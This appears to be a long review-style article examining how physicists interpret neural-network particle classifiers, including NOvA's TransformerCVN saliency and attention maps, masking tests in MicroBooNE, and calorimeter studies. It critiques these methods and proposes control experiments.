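Averaging requires alignment, because otherwise a feature 30 cm from the vertex would land in a different place for each particle. But NOvA's pixels are nearly three times as long along the beam as across it, so 50 pixels cover 7.3 m along the beam and 2.6 m across it. Shmakov and colleagues don't mention correcting for this in the rotation. Without a correction, the same distance on the profile represents different physical distances, depending on the particle's direction.

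### What the profiles showed

The muon maps were the clearest. Charge near the vertex favoured "muon" over the showering particles. In the comparison with photons, charge at wide angles to the particle's direction favoured "photon", while charge far along that direction favoured "muon". The muon's one-dimensional profile extended farther than the others and stayed flat through its middle third. These patterns fit a particle that leaves a long, thin track and loses energy at a nearly constant rate.

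For electrons and photons, Shmakov and colleagues expected to see the photon gap, and they report that charge far from the vertex contributed more to "photon". The photon's profile started later than the electron's, though they do not measure how much later. But they write that the electron–photon maps looked "more isotropic" than those involving muons, meaning that they varied less with direction, and they attribute this to both particles showering.

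The delay is evidence about where the network is sensitive. A network that had learned the gap would produce it, but so might one that had learned that photon showers reach their maximum deeper in the detector. The gap also lies between the vertex and the shower, and a prong's own image contains only the prong's hits. Psihas and colleagues added images of the whole event to ProngCVN partly so that it could use a prong's distance from the vertex. At a threshold that kept 90% of photons, adding them cut the share of other particles accepted from 24.6% to 14.5%. A saliency profile around one prong can't show whether the network compares the prong with the rest of the event.

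### Attention scores

The second kind of evidence comes from the attention layers. Each layer $k$ has a matrix $A_k$ whose entries are the weights with which one prong's or event's list of numbers draws on another's. Shmakov and colleagues multiplied the matrices of all the layers together,

$$A = A_6A_5A_4A_3A_2A_1,$$

to get a total weight for each pair, then combined the logarithms of these weights by particle type and averaged over events.

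The results matched the physics of the interactions. Electrons had a large weight in predicting charged-current electron-neutrino events, as did muons for muon-neutrino events and photons from neutral pions for neutral-current events, in which the outgoing neutrino escapes unseen. When the network labelled individual prongs, the prongs with the most weight for each particle type were generally of that same type, although the image of the whole event had more weight than any prong. Shmakov and colleagues caution that a high weight shows that an input is important for telling classes apart, not that it is positively associated with a class.

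Even that may be too strong, because an attention weight doesn't by itself determine how much information passes. The network multiplies each weight by a list of numbers, so a weight of 0.1 on a list of size 5 contributes more (0.5) than a weight of 0.9 on a list of size 0.1 (0.09). A standard transformer layer also adds the mixed information to its input, and the product of matrices omits this direct path. The older event network was just as accurate without separate prong images, so the prong information given high attention weights may only duplicate what the event image already provides.

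Legge, Wang and colleagues show in *Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?* that the size of a number inside a network can be a misleading guide to its importance. Particle Transformer, which classifies jets, sets the attention weights in each layer by adding two terms, one learned from the particles and one computed from physical relations between pairs of them, such as the angle separating them. The first term was often 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the second, yet setting the second to zero in the trained network reduced accuracy from 0.861 to 0.405. The second term changed which particle received the most attention in only 3.6% of cases, but 85.4% of particles were affected by such a change somewhere in the network. A version trained without this term from the start reached an accuracy of 0.849, so the task hardly requires the term, even though the original trained network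 relied on it.

Legge and colleagues also compared trained and untrained networks, a control that the NOvA attention study lacks. They used top-quark jets that contain an electron or muon. The trained network paid more attention to that particle, even though its inputs didn't include particle types. The comparison shows that training produced this pattern, but not how the network uses it, and Legge and colleagues warn against treating attention maps as complete explanations.

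### What an uninformed network would produce

Shmakov and colleagues also do not describe comparing their saliency maps with those from an untrained network. They do not subtract the average input image, put error bars on the profiles, or say in advance which results would count against their claim. These omissions matter because the procedure itself could create some of the features they report.

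A network could have a photon score with the same small slope at every lit pixel and zero slope elsewhere. Its average saliency at a given distance from the vertex would then be proportional to the average number of lit pixels there. Electrons light pixels from the vertex onwards, while photons light none until they convert, and only $1-e^{-1/2}$, or 39%, have converted by half the mean conversion distance. A profile made only from true photons would therefore start farther from the vertex than one made only from true electrons, although the network responds to both in the same way. Muons would have the longest profile only because they leave the longest tracks.

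The version that uses all the prongs is less affected by differences between the input images, because every map is made from the same ones. If the photon and electron maps differ, the network must respond differently for the two labels. Shmakov and colleagues do not say which version they used for the one-dimensional profiles. Plotting the average image of each particle type beside its saliency profile would show how much of the profile comes from the input alone.

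Khot, Neubauer and Roy found a clear case of this problem in networks that separate top-quark jets from ordinary ones (*A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, 2023). They used layerwise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. The method gave some of the highest scores to momenta that barely differed between the two kinds of jet. Most of each score reflected the input's average value, which is the same for every jet and so can't help classify them. After they subtracted the average's contribution, the ranking agreed much better with those of two other methods. Plain saliency doesn't divide up the output this way, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but it shows why any such study should include a comparison with the average input.

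Blurring also creates a problem specific to sparse images, because it partly fills the gaps that the procedure is meant to reveal. A Gaussian blur of one pixel leaves a lone hit with 16% of its charge and spreads nearly all the rest over a block of 25 pixels. In an even line of hits, a gap of one pixel fills to 60% of the line's charge, and each pixel in a gap of two, about 29 cm along the beam, fills to 36%. If the added noise covers the whole image, it also makes all 8,000 pixels in a view nonzero instead of about 67, and the sparse convolutions run at positions they would normally skip. The saliency values describe the network's response to images quite unlike those it was trained on.

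However, a step like this is hard to avoid. An empty pixel has no position in the sparse network, and adding even a faint hit creates one, so the output can jump instead of changing smoothly. The derivative may therefore not exist at the pixels that matter most for a gap. Sliding the shower towards the vertex avoids this problem because it compares the scores of two realistic images and needs no derivative.

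Error bars would have to cover variation between prongs and variation between trained networks. Noise that differs from prong to prong shrinks with the square root of the number of prongs, so averaging over 50,000 photons reduces it by a factor of about 220. This averaging does not reduce differences between networks. Two copies trained from different starting weights might reach the same accuracy with different profiles, and detecting this requires retraining the network.

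The lack of a stated prediction is less serious for the photon gap than for an unfamiliar feature, since physicists had used the gap to identify photons long before this network. But it is hard to say which map would have counted as evidence against the gap interpretation. A sharp difference between electrons and photons would have supported it, and the rather isotropic difference that appeared was explained by the fact that both particles shower.

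### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made untrained-network controls well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed. They took networks trained on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not predict for new images.

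Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients in the backward pass. It produced almost the same maps after randomisation. These maps looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects, much as a simple edge detector does without any training. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which weights a late layer's activations by their gradients, changed substantially.

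A third group of methods, which multiply the gradient by the input or do something similar, was harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of the object after randomisation, though the signs of the values were scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues traced the outline to the input, and the effect was especially strong for sparse images such as handwritten digits, where most of the background is zero. NOvA's images are much sparser than digits. TransformerCVN's maps are plain gradients, but sparse convolutions may have a similar effect by limiting the response to places where the image has charge.

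Later work has broadly supported the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it examined that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation, but that the results depended on how the weights were randomised. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both of the original tests, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new image classifier and found that its maps changed considerably.

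This record gives some reason to expect that TransformerCVN's individual saliency maps depend on its training, but less reason to expect the same of the averaged profiles. Single maps from an untrained network may look like noise and still average to the shape of a track, because alignment puts all the tracks in the same place. The relevant control is to run the entire procedure on several untrained copies of the network and compare their final profiles with the trained network's.

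In jet physics, *Do graph neural networks learn traditional jet substructure?* (2022) came close to such a control by following a network called ParticleNet through its training. The paper also used relevance propagation, but applied it to the connections between particles. The distribution of important connections between the jet's dense cores changed during training. A pattern that develops during training can't come from the input images alone, although it may still reflect something other than the physics it resembles.

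### A salient pixel with no signal

Passing the randomisation check doesn't mean that a bright pixel contains information about the particle. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two inputs. Pixel 1 holds a signal $s$ plus noise $d$, and pixel 2 holds the same noise alone:

$$x_1 = s+d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best estimate of the signal is

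$$\hat s = x_1-x_2 = s.$$

The saliency is $\partial\hat s/\partial x_1 = 1$ for pixel 1 and $\partial\hat s/\partial x_2 = -1$ for pixel 2. The two pixels are equally salient, although the second contains no signal. It helps only by letting the classifier remove the noise from the first. Let $s$ be $+1$ for photons and $-1$ for electrons, in equal numbers, and let $d$ follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Pixel 2 alone gives an accuracy of 50%, pixel 1 alone gives 69%, and the difference between them gives 100%.

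Statisticians call an input like pixel 2 a suppressor, and it can even be the brightest pixel in the map. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) works out the general case, in which the noise can enter the two inputs with different strengths. If pixel 2 receives half as much of the noise as pixel 1, the classifier has to double pixel 2 before subtracting it, so pixel 2's saliency is twice that of pixel 1.

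Something like this could easily happen in NOvA. Psihas and colleagues note that prongs often include hits from more than one particle, because particles cross the same cells. Suppose pixel 1 lies where a photon's shower begins, pixel 2 lies closer to the vertex, and a proton deposits charge in both. A good classifier uses pixel 2 to subtract the proton's charge from pixel 1. Its saliency map is then negative near the vertex and positive farther out, as one would expect from a network that had learned the photon gap. But the charge in pixel 2 is the same on average for photons and electrons here, so it provides no evidence of a gap.

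Other saliency methods may not help. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that for linear models several gradient-based methods, including relevance propagation, reduce to the classifier's weights, which are $1$ and $-1$ here. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that explanation methods fail to distinguish suppressors from confounders, such as a watermark that appears mostly on images of one class. The difference matters to a physicist because a network that relies on a confounder may fail on real data, since the association is an accident of the training sample, whereas one that uses a suppressor may be correcting for noise as it should.

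Smoothing can also create suppressors. *EXACT* (2024) explains that when test images have a smoothed background, pixels outside the object become correlated with pixels inside it, and explanation methods tend to mark the outside pixels as important. Shmakov and colleagues blurred their images only after training, so the network can't have learned subtraction from the blur. It could have learned it from overlapping particles, which were in the training images.

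The two-pixel classifier passes the randomisation check as well, because its map consists of its weights and changes whenever they do. A simple way to expose the suppressor is to calculate how each pixel varies with the classifier's output over many events. If signal and noise are independent, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,\hat s)=\mathrm{Var}(s), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2,\hat s)=0,$$

so pixel 1 stands out and pixel 2 disappears. A covariance map has the opposite weakness, in that it also highlights pixels that the network ignores but that happen to vary with its output. The two maps together are more informative than either alone.

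### What averaging can and cannot fix

The two-pixel classifier has the same saliency map for every event, so averaging over a million events still gives $1$ and $-1$, with more confidence. Averaging also preserves any other distortion that affects all events in the same direction, including distortions from blurring and the shape of the input.

Averaging saliency maps removes noise that varies from event to event and can reveal a weak response that occurs at the same distance from the vertex in many events. It also prevents a researcher from basing a claim on a few attractive single maps.

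Responses that change sign between events are a different matter. Take a classifier whose output is $f=x_1x_2$, where each input is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The output depends on nothing but these two inputs, yet the saliency of the first is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=x_2,$$

which averages to zero. A particle classifier could use relations of this kind, such as whether two showers point back to the same vertex. An average map could be blank where the most interesting physics takes place.

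Average maps could also support a more quantitative test. If a network treats charge inside each photon's gap as evidence against a photon, the average map for true photons should be negative near the vertex. The strength of this response should fall with distance $z$ roughly as $e^{-z/\lambda}$, the fraction of photons that have not yet converted. Comparing the measured fall-off with the known value of $\lambda$ would test a specific prediction rather than a general resemblance, though blurring and overlapping particles would complicate the comparison.

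### Comparing explanation methods

Recent comparisons of explanation methods on detector and jet networks have found rather little agreement in the features they identify, so the choice of method matters.

Even plain saliency can behave differently in closely related networks. Dimitrova, Kozhuharov and Petkov (2025), in *Applicability evaluation of selected xAI methods for machine learning algorithms*, trained three networks to find pulses in simulated signals from scintillating crystals. The networks differed only in the size of the last filter or in the function applied to the final output. In one network, the gradients were very small at the pulses and alternated rapidly in pure noise, while in the other two the gradients around the pulses were larger. Someone reading the first network's map literally might conclude that it finds pulses by looking at the noise. Dimitrova and colleagues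 got the most understandable results from occlusion, which replaces part of the input and measures the effect.

Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025), in *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, studied NuGraph2, a network that sorts individual hits in MicroBooNE's liquid-argon detector with about 95% accuracy. The network treats an event as a graph, in which the hits are nodes and the connections between them are edges. Voetberg and colleagues applied GNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of edges that can reproduce the network's output, but it rated nearly all the edges as about equally important.

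They judged the selected edges with two fidelity scores, where $G$ is the full graph, $G_E$ the selected part and $f$ the network's score:

$$\text{Fidelity}_- = f(G)-f(G_E), \qquad \text{Fidelity}_+ = f(G)-f(G\setminus G_E).$$

A good explanation has a Fidelity₋ near 0, because the selected part is sufficient, and a Fidelity₊ near 1, because the network fails without it. For one badly misclassified event, both scores were about 0.95 in every variant of the method, so the selected part was as inadequate on its own as the remainder.

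Voetberg and colleagues attribute the scores to redundancy among the edges. As evidence, they report that limiting each hit to 20 edges caused no significant loss of performance, and that a limit of 12, which removed about 13% of the edges in most events, caused only a very small loss. This explanation doesn't easily fit the scores, because if the edges were redundant, removing the selected ones should do little harm and Fidelity₊ should be low. The network may instead have failed on both halves of the divided graph because each looked so unlike a normal event. Voetberg and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough to establish what the network has learned.

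The broadest comparison so far is *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly, 2026), which applied three explanation methods to three networks that separate ordinary jets from those of Higgs bosons and top quarks. Patel and Ganguly represented each jet in the Lund plane. Physicists construct this plane by undoing the jet's branching one step at a time and plotting each splitting by its angle $\Delta$ and its transverse momentum $k_T$, which measures how hard the splitting is. Different physical processes fill different regions of the plane, so a map of important splittings has a fairly direct physical meaning.

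The methods were GNNExplainer, GradCAM and GNNShap. GNNShap estimates how much an edge changes the output on average when it is added to different subsets of the other edges. For Higgs jets in Particle Transformer, GNNShap put nearly all the weight on the hard splitting that produces the jet's two cores. The other two methods spread the weight over the whole plane, including soft splittings that theory describes less reliably. Patel and Ganguly regard both patterns as physical and suggest that the methods capture different aspects of the network. That may be right, but if quite different maps can all be interpreted physically, a match with physics is weak evidence for any one of them.

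To measure agreement, Patel and Ganguly used each method's importance weights $w_j$ to compute an average of each Lund-plane quantity $F$ over a jet's splittings:

$$\bar F = \frac{\sum_j w_jF_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They then correlated these averages between methods. The coefficients ranged from −0.34 to 0.92 depending on the network, the type of jet and the quantity, and many were below 0.3. GNNExplainer and GradCAM usually agreed better with each other than with GNNShap.

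Patel and Ganguly also correlated the averages with standard jet observables and concluded that all three networks had rediscovered them. Their main example is $\tau_{21}$, which is low for jets with two cores. They write that Particle Transformer's discriminant is close to $\tau_{21}$ in function, citing a correlation of +0.65 for $\ln k_T$ with GNNShap in Higgs jets of lower momentum. Their table of correlations with $\tau_{21}$ gives −0.36 for this case. The value 0.654 is in a different table, where it measures the agreement between GNNExplainer and GNNShap. The highest correlation for Higgs jets in the $\tau_{21}$ table is 0.58, for the splitting angle at higher momentum, which corresponds to about a third of the variance.

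A more basic problem is that $\bar F$ can correlate with $\tau_{21}$ regardless of what the network has learned. Jets with wide, hard splittings differ in $\tau_{21}$ from jets without them, so even weighting all splittings equally would probably give some correlation. The tables cover only the three explanation methods and include no equal-weight or untrained baseline. The same problem affects what Patel and Ganguly call their strongest check. They find almost no correlation between the observables and the splitting's orientation around the jet, $\psi$, which according to theory should be irrelevant to classification. But if $\psi$ is random and unrelated to $\tau_{21}$, its weighted average will be close to uncorrelated with $\tau_{21}$ for almost any set of weights.

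The fidelity scores are more convincing for jets with several cores. In Particle Transformer, removing the edges that GNNShap rated highly destroyed the network's confidence in Higgs and top jets, and keeping only those edges preserved it. For ordinary jets, removal made little difference. Patel and Ganguly explain that no single splitting identifies an ordinary jet, so the network must rely on the overall pattern of soft radiation. The network may also classify a jet as ordinary by default when it finds no hard splitting. Patel and Ganguly propose removing the same number of edges at random for comparison, but have not yet done so. This would help to show how much the ranking of edges matters.

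Patel and Ganguly find no best method and recommend using several. They prefer GNNShap for two of the networks and GradCAM for ParticleNet, partly because those pairings gave the strongest correlations with known observables. Choosing methods this way makes the correlations useless for testing whether the network learned the observables, since they would have set aside a method that disagreed with known physics. They acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove a network computes an observable, and that all their results come from one simulated sample. In a September talk, *Jet Taggers Rediscover the Energy Correlators*, Ganguly (2026) presented the comparison together with experiments that alter the network's internal signals, which can test the network's use of a feature more directly than importance scores can.

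## Masking and editing parts of the image

Researchers can test whether a network depends on a feature by removing the feature, running the network again and comparing the two scores. The change can be much larger than a saliency map suggests. Suppose a network gives a photon a score of 0.99, and closing the gap lowers the raw output behind that score by 6. The slope of the logistic function at 0.99 is about 0.01, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.06, but the score actually drops by about 0.79, to 0.20.

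If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the edited one, then for a smooth network

$$f(x')-f(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\cdot(x'-x)\,dt.$$

Comparing the scores before and after an edit gives the total change along the whole path, whereas a saliency map gives only the slope at $t=0$. The comparison also works where the derivative doesn't exist, as can happen in sparse networks like NOvA's. But the results are hard to interpret because most edits change several physical features at once.

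### A sliding mask in MicroBooNE

Abratenko and colleagues trained MicroBooNE's network on 60,000 simulated images of five particle types. They then masked parts of images to check whether the network relied on physical features, such as dE/dx in the trunk, or on something extraneous.

Researchers set every pixel to zero in a 9 by 9 pixel box at the top left corner of an image, ran the network and recorded its score for each particle type. They repeated this with the box at every position across the image. Plotting each score at the centre of the box gives one map per particle type, in which low values mark regions that the network relied on. Each side of the box covers about 3 cm, roughly the length of a particle shower's trunk.

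The published maps come from a simulated event in which an electron, a photon and a proton leave the same vertex. The proton score fell significantly when the box covered the proton's Bragg peak. A proton with 6 cm left to travel already loses about four times as much energy per centimetre as a fast muon, so the stretch of track just before the box was still bright. The network therefore seems to have relied on the peak itself, or on how the track ended. A few very bright pixels in a shower also raised the proton score slightly, which suggests the network responds to dense charge wherever it occurs.

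The photon score fell to about 0.3 when the box covered the photon's trunk. It rose to nearly 1 when the box covered pixels joining the proton to the electron, opening a new gap between them. The electron score hardly changed, which Abratenko and colleagues attribute to the many electron-like features in both showers. In images of single photons, masking the trunk lowered the photon score and raised the electron score.

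Abratenko and colleagues conclude that the network had properly learned a few key features of photons. The evidence that it learned to use the trunk is fairly good. Hiding the trunk also lengthens the photon's gap by up to 3 cm, which should have made a network that relied only on the gap more confident, but this network became less confident.

The evidence that the network uses the gap is weaker. Masking can't test the photon's own gap, because the pixels there are already zero. The evidence comes entirely from the gap that the mask created beside the electron, and that mask also hid part of the electron's trunk. A network that measured only trunk charge might have responded in the same way. With the first few centimetres hidden, it would have measured the electron's shower farther along, where several particles may travel side by side and deposit as much charge as a photon's trunk.

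One event can show that a response is possible, but not how common it is. Abratenko and colleagues do not say how many single-photon images they masked. A larger test would not need much computing, because the simulation records where each proton stops and where each photon converts, and a researcher could mask only those places. A full map takes about 250,000 runs of the network, while testing 10,000 protons, each with and without its Bragg peak, would take 20,000.

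### Muons mistaken for pions

Abratenko and colleagues think their network probably distinguishes muons from charged pions mainly by kinks, which are more common in pion tracks. In simulated pion images they inspected by eye, the network gave high pion scores and low muon scores when a kink was visible, and the reverse when it was not.

In two other examples, the network misidentified the particle. A pion without a kink in its track scored 0.93 as a muon and 0.10 as a pion. A muon that had scattered, leaving a kink in its track, scored 0.97 as a pion and 0.27 as a muon.

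Errors like these can be better evidence than correct answers. When the network correctly identifies a pion with a kink, it may be responding to the kink or to anything else that distinguishes pions from muons. When a muon has a kink, the kink suggests a pion, but the particle's other properties suggest a muon. Suppose a network that relies on kinks labels 90% of such muons as pions, and a network that relies on other features labels 10% of them as pions. One such error then multiplies the odds that the network relies on kinks by 9. If both networks correctly label 90% of pions with kinks, a correct label leaves the odds unchanged.

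By this reasoning, the muon with a kink is much more informative than the pion without one. A pion that never interacts looks so much like a muon that almost any classifier would misclassify it, including one that calls every long, thin track a muon.

Ogawa (2021), in *Application of CNN to a fine segmented scintillator detector*, simulated a different kind of detector, a block of plastic scintillator cubes 1 cm across, and trained networks to identify the same five particle types. The better network was about 94% accurate, and its main weakness was again mistaking pions for muons. Ogawa attributes this to pions that don't interact and so leave no kink. The muon sample also became less pure at higher momentum, where pions travel farther before decaying. Both results would be expected if many pion images lack the information needed to identify the particle, so they provide little evidence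 about how the network handles visible kinks.

MicroBooNE's muon with a kink is a single case, and Abratenko and colleagues don't report how many such muons the network identified correctly. Editing the tracks would show more clearly whether the network relies on kinks. One could rotate the part of a pion's track beyond the kink until the track is straight, leaving the charge along it unchanged, and bend straight muon tracks in the same way. If the network relies on kinks, the pion score should fall for the straightened pion tracks and rise for the bent muon tracks.

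### What else a mask changes

The main objection to masking is that it produces images unlike any in the training sample, and training controls a network's output only for images similar to those it trained on. When a square hole is cut in a particle track, the score may drop because the feature is missing or because the image is unusual. With photons, the hole can also look like a gap, so the test creates the feature it is meant to test for.

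As a control, a researcher could put a hole of the same size in the middle of the proton's track, or remove the same amount of charge from somewhere else. If the proton score falls just as far, the drop isn't specific to the Bragg peak. The researcher could also replace the peak with the charge density of the stretch before it, so that the track keeps its length and loses only the final rise in dE/dx.

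Training the network on images with random holes would make holes familiar, but it would also produce a different network, which might rely less on any one region. Masking tests on the new network would then be of limited use for understanding the original.

### Varying the gap and the trunk separately

A better design changes the gap and the trunk independently. It uses four versions of one simulated shower, with a proton track to mark the vertex. The shower starts either at the vertex or 10 cm away, and its trunk has the charge of either one particle (about 2.1 MeV/cm) or two (about 4.2 MeV/cm). The table shows the label each kind of network would give.

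| What the network relies on | No gap, single charge | Gap, single charge | No gap, double charge | Gap, double charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap only | Electron | Photon | Electron | Photon |
| Trunk only | Electron | Electron | Photon | Photon |
| Photon only if both are present | Electron | Electron | Electron | Photon |
| Photon if either is present | Electron | Photon | Photon | Photon |
| Neither | Same label | Same label | Same label | Same label |

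All four combinations occur naturally, so the objection about unfamiliar images is weaker here. Electrons have no gap and a single charge, and most photons have a gap and a double charge. A photon that converts almost immediately has a double charge without a visible gap, and one that undergoes Compton scattering has a gap followed by a single charge. A researcher can also have GEANT4 start either an electron or an electron–positron pair at the chosen point instead of editing pixels. This avoids artificial edges, but unlike pixel editing, it also changes the rest of the shower, so it makes sense to do both.

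The size of each effect can be measured as well. Let $s_{gt}$ be the network's raw photon output, with $g=1$ if there is a gap and $t=1$ if the trunk has double charge. The average effects of the gap and the trunk, and the interaction between them, are

$$G=\tfrac12\big[(s_{10}-s_{00})+(s_{11}-s_{01})\big],\qquad T=\tfrac12\big[(s_{01}-s_{00})+(s_{11}-s_{10})\big],$$

$$I=s_{11}-s_{10}-s_{01}+s_{00}.$$

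There is a natural standard for $I$. If gap and trunk charge vary independently within each particle type, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\gamma\mid g,t)}{P(e\mid g,t)}=\ln\frac{P(\gamma)}{P(e)}+\ln\frac{P(g\mid\gamma)}{P(g\mid e)}+\ln\frac{P(t\mid\gamma)}{P(t\mid e)}.$$

The evidence from the two features is additive, so a network that weighs them correctly should have $I$ close to zero. A large positive $I$ would mean the network gives trunk charge more weight when there is also a gap.

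Using raw outputs matters here because the logistic function can make features appear to interact when they don't. Suppose the raw outputs are $-4$ with neither feature, $0$ with only the gap, $-1$ with only the double charge and $3$ with both. The gap adds 4 in each case, so there is no interaction. The logistic function converts these outputs to scores of 0.02, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.95, so the gap adds 0.48 to the score with a single charge and 0.68 with a double charge. This difference looks like an interaction but comes only from the function's shape.

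Moving a shower away from the vertex also moves its brightest part deeper into the detector, so a higher photon score could be due to the depth rather than the gap. One could test this by comparing showers that start at the vertex and develop late with showers that start farther away and develop early, chosen so that their brightest parts are equally deep. If the photon score is still higher for the second group, depth alone can't explain the effect.

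### Removing whole detector subsystems

Masking can also remove the input from an entire detector subsystem. In *Towards foundation-style models for energy-frontier heterogeneous neutrino detectors*, Alonso-Monsalve, Cufino and colleagues (2026) simulated FASERCAL, a proposed neutrino detector at CERN. Neutrinos interact in 3DCAL, a finely divided block of scintillator. Behind it are two calorimeters (dense blocks that absorb particles and measure their energy) and a muon spectrometer. The researchers trained a network on all four subsystems, then suppressed the input from one at a time and ran the network again without retraining it.

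Without 3DCAL, the AUC for identifying the type of neutrino interaction, averaged over classes, fell from 0.928 to 0.806. The mean error in locating the vertex rose from 21 mm to 966 mm. The other subsystems had more specific effects:

- Removing the hadronic calorimeter, which measures particles such as pions and protons, lowered the AUC for neutral-current events from 0.939 to 0.854.
- Removing the muon spectrometer lowered the AUC for tau neutrinos whose tau decays to a muon from 0.848 to 0.751.
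- Removing the electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures electrons and photons, roughly doubled the spread of errors in the visible energy, from 0.207 to 0.417.

Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues say the pattern matches the detector's design but doesn't prove that the network has learned a reconstruction procedure people could follow. They also caution against ranking the subsystems by importance. A shower that leaks from one subsystem into the next affects both, so when one input is suppressed, the other still contains some information about what happened in the first.

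The vertex result is the most striking but the weakest evidence of what the network learned, because the vertices lie inside 3DCAL and any network would have trouble locating them without it. The more specific losses are better evidence, since they show that the network uses the muon spectrometer mainly for events with muons. But muons leave their signal there, and a network could use that signal without having learned anything about how muons lose energy. As with smaller masks, some of the loss may also come from giving the network a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

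### Similar particles in calorimeters

Calorimeters present some especially hard cases, and one of them is telling a single photon from a neutral pion. The pion decays into two photons, and if they share its energy $E$ equally, the angle between them is about

$$\theta\approx\frac{2m_\pi}{E},$$

where $m_\pi$ is 0.135 GeV. At 50 GeV this is only 0.0054 radians. Frid and Barak (2025), in *Enhancing Photon Identification with Neural Network Methods*, simulated a calorimeter with cells about 0.025 wide in angular units, and two-thirds of the photon pairs were closer together than that.

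One study compared a convolutional network that received the energy in each cell with boosted decision trees, which combine many short sequences of yes-or-no tests. The trees received 20 standard measures of shower shape. When both were set to accept 0.1% of neutral pions, the trees kept about 22% of photons on average between 10 and 100 GeV, and the network kept about 46%. The network must therefore have used information that the trees could not extract from those 20 measures.

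Frid and Barak also edited the images by multiplying every cell's energy by a single factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The network's average efficiency changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the network relied more on the pattern of energy in the shower than on the total energy.

Frid and Barak then tested whether the relevant pattern was the separation between the two photons. Training the network to predict this separation as a second task improved its classification. But the predicted separation was a worse classifier than the network's ordinary score, so they conclude that the second task helped by improving the features the network learned, not because the separation itself was useful for classification. That conclusion seems too strong, because a network trained only to predict the separation still kept 41.6% of photons, nearly twice as many as the decision trees.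 A more direct test would move the two photons of a simulated pion closer together while keeping their total energy fixed, and check whether the photon score rises.

Protons and charged pions differ for another reason. Protons are baryons, particles whose total number, counting antibaryons as negative, does not change in these collisions. According to De Vita, Abhishek and colleagues (2025), in *Hadron Identification Prospects With Granular Calorimeters*, the most energetic particle produced when a proton strikes a nucleus is therefore usually another baryon, which leaves less energy for neutral pions. A charged pion can pass most of its energy to a neutral pion, whose photons produce a compact, bright shower. So proton showers should be wider on average and deposit slightly less visible energy.

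De Vita, Abhishek and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of high-energy proton-pion separation in granular calorimeters*, trained networks to distinguish protons from pions in a simulated calorimeter made of lead tungstate crystal. Accuracy fell from 93.8% at 10 GeV to 67.2% at 100 GeV. They suggest that high-energy showers contain more secondary collisions, which average out the differences between the two particles.

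The researchers trained a new network for each set of inputs instead of removing inputs from a trained network. At 10 GeV, the positions of the cells alone gave an accuracy of 74.6%. Adding time raised this to 80.5%, adding energy raised it to 91.5%, and adding both raised it to 93.8%. Time added about 6 percentage points without energy but only about 2 with it, so time and energy provide some of the same information.

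Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it measures how much useful information the inputs contain, not what any one network relies on. If two inputs carry the same information, removing either and retraining will reduce performance very little, even if the original network depended entirely on one of them.

The large benefit from energy may also have a simpler cause than neutral pions. De Vita and colleagues gave both particles the same total energy, including mass energy. The proton's mass energy, 0.94 GeV, can't go into the shower because baryon number is conserved, while the pion's can. The proton therefore has about 9% less energy to deposit at 10 GeV, but only about 1% less at 100 GeV. This shrinking difference could explain part of the fall in accuracy. Repeating the test with the same energy available for the shower from both particles would show how much.

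*Particle Identification Studies Using a Highly Granular Crystal Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (Rolph, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest matches between a classifier and physical expectations. A graph network and boosted decision trees each reached an AUC of 0.996 in sorting simulated particles into electrons, hadrons that shower, and particles that cross the calorimeter as a simple track.

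They then calculated Shapley values for the decision trees. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a variable is added to different subsets of the others. Researchers can approximate a missing variable by filling in random values from other events, so the method is a systematic form of masking. The trees identified electrons by compact, shallow showers with little energy in the last layer. They identified showering hadrons by wide showers with little energy in the first two layers, and tracks by narrow, even deposits that reached the back.

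These results are what a physicist would expect, but they are for the decision trees, not the graph network. The two classifiers had the same overall AUC, but the trees were better at electrons and the graph network was better at tracks. Physicists had also chosen the trees' inputs, which were shower measurements such as depth and width, so any accurate classifier using them would probably look physically sensible. The study did not include photons.

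Rolph and colleagues got the labels for the two kinds of hadron from another graph network, which they had trained to separate muons from pions. They counted pions that it couldn't separate from muons as tracks. Shapley values for this network suggested that it relied mainly on how much energy each crystal bar recorded, and little on the bar's position. Shuffling the energies among the active bars would test this directly, since the output should stay about the same if position matters little.

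### Written reasons

Some newer classifiers can also give reasons in words. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Neutrino Event Classification in High-Energy Physics*, Sagar, Yu and colleagues (2026) took Llama 3.2 Vision, a Meta model that takes images and text and produces text, and trained it further on simulated neutrino events in liquid argon. It classified events with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.86 for a similar network without language. When asked to explain a label, it can write, for example, that the image contains a long muon track or an electromagnetic shower.

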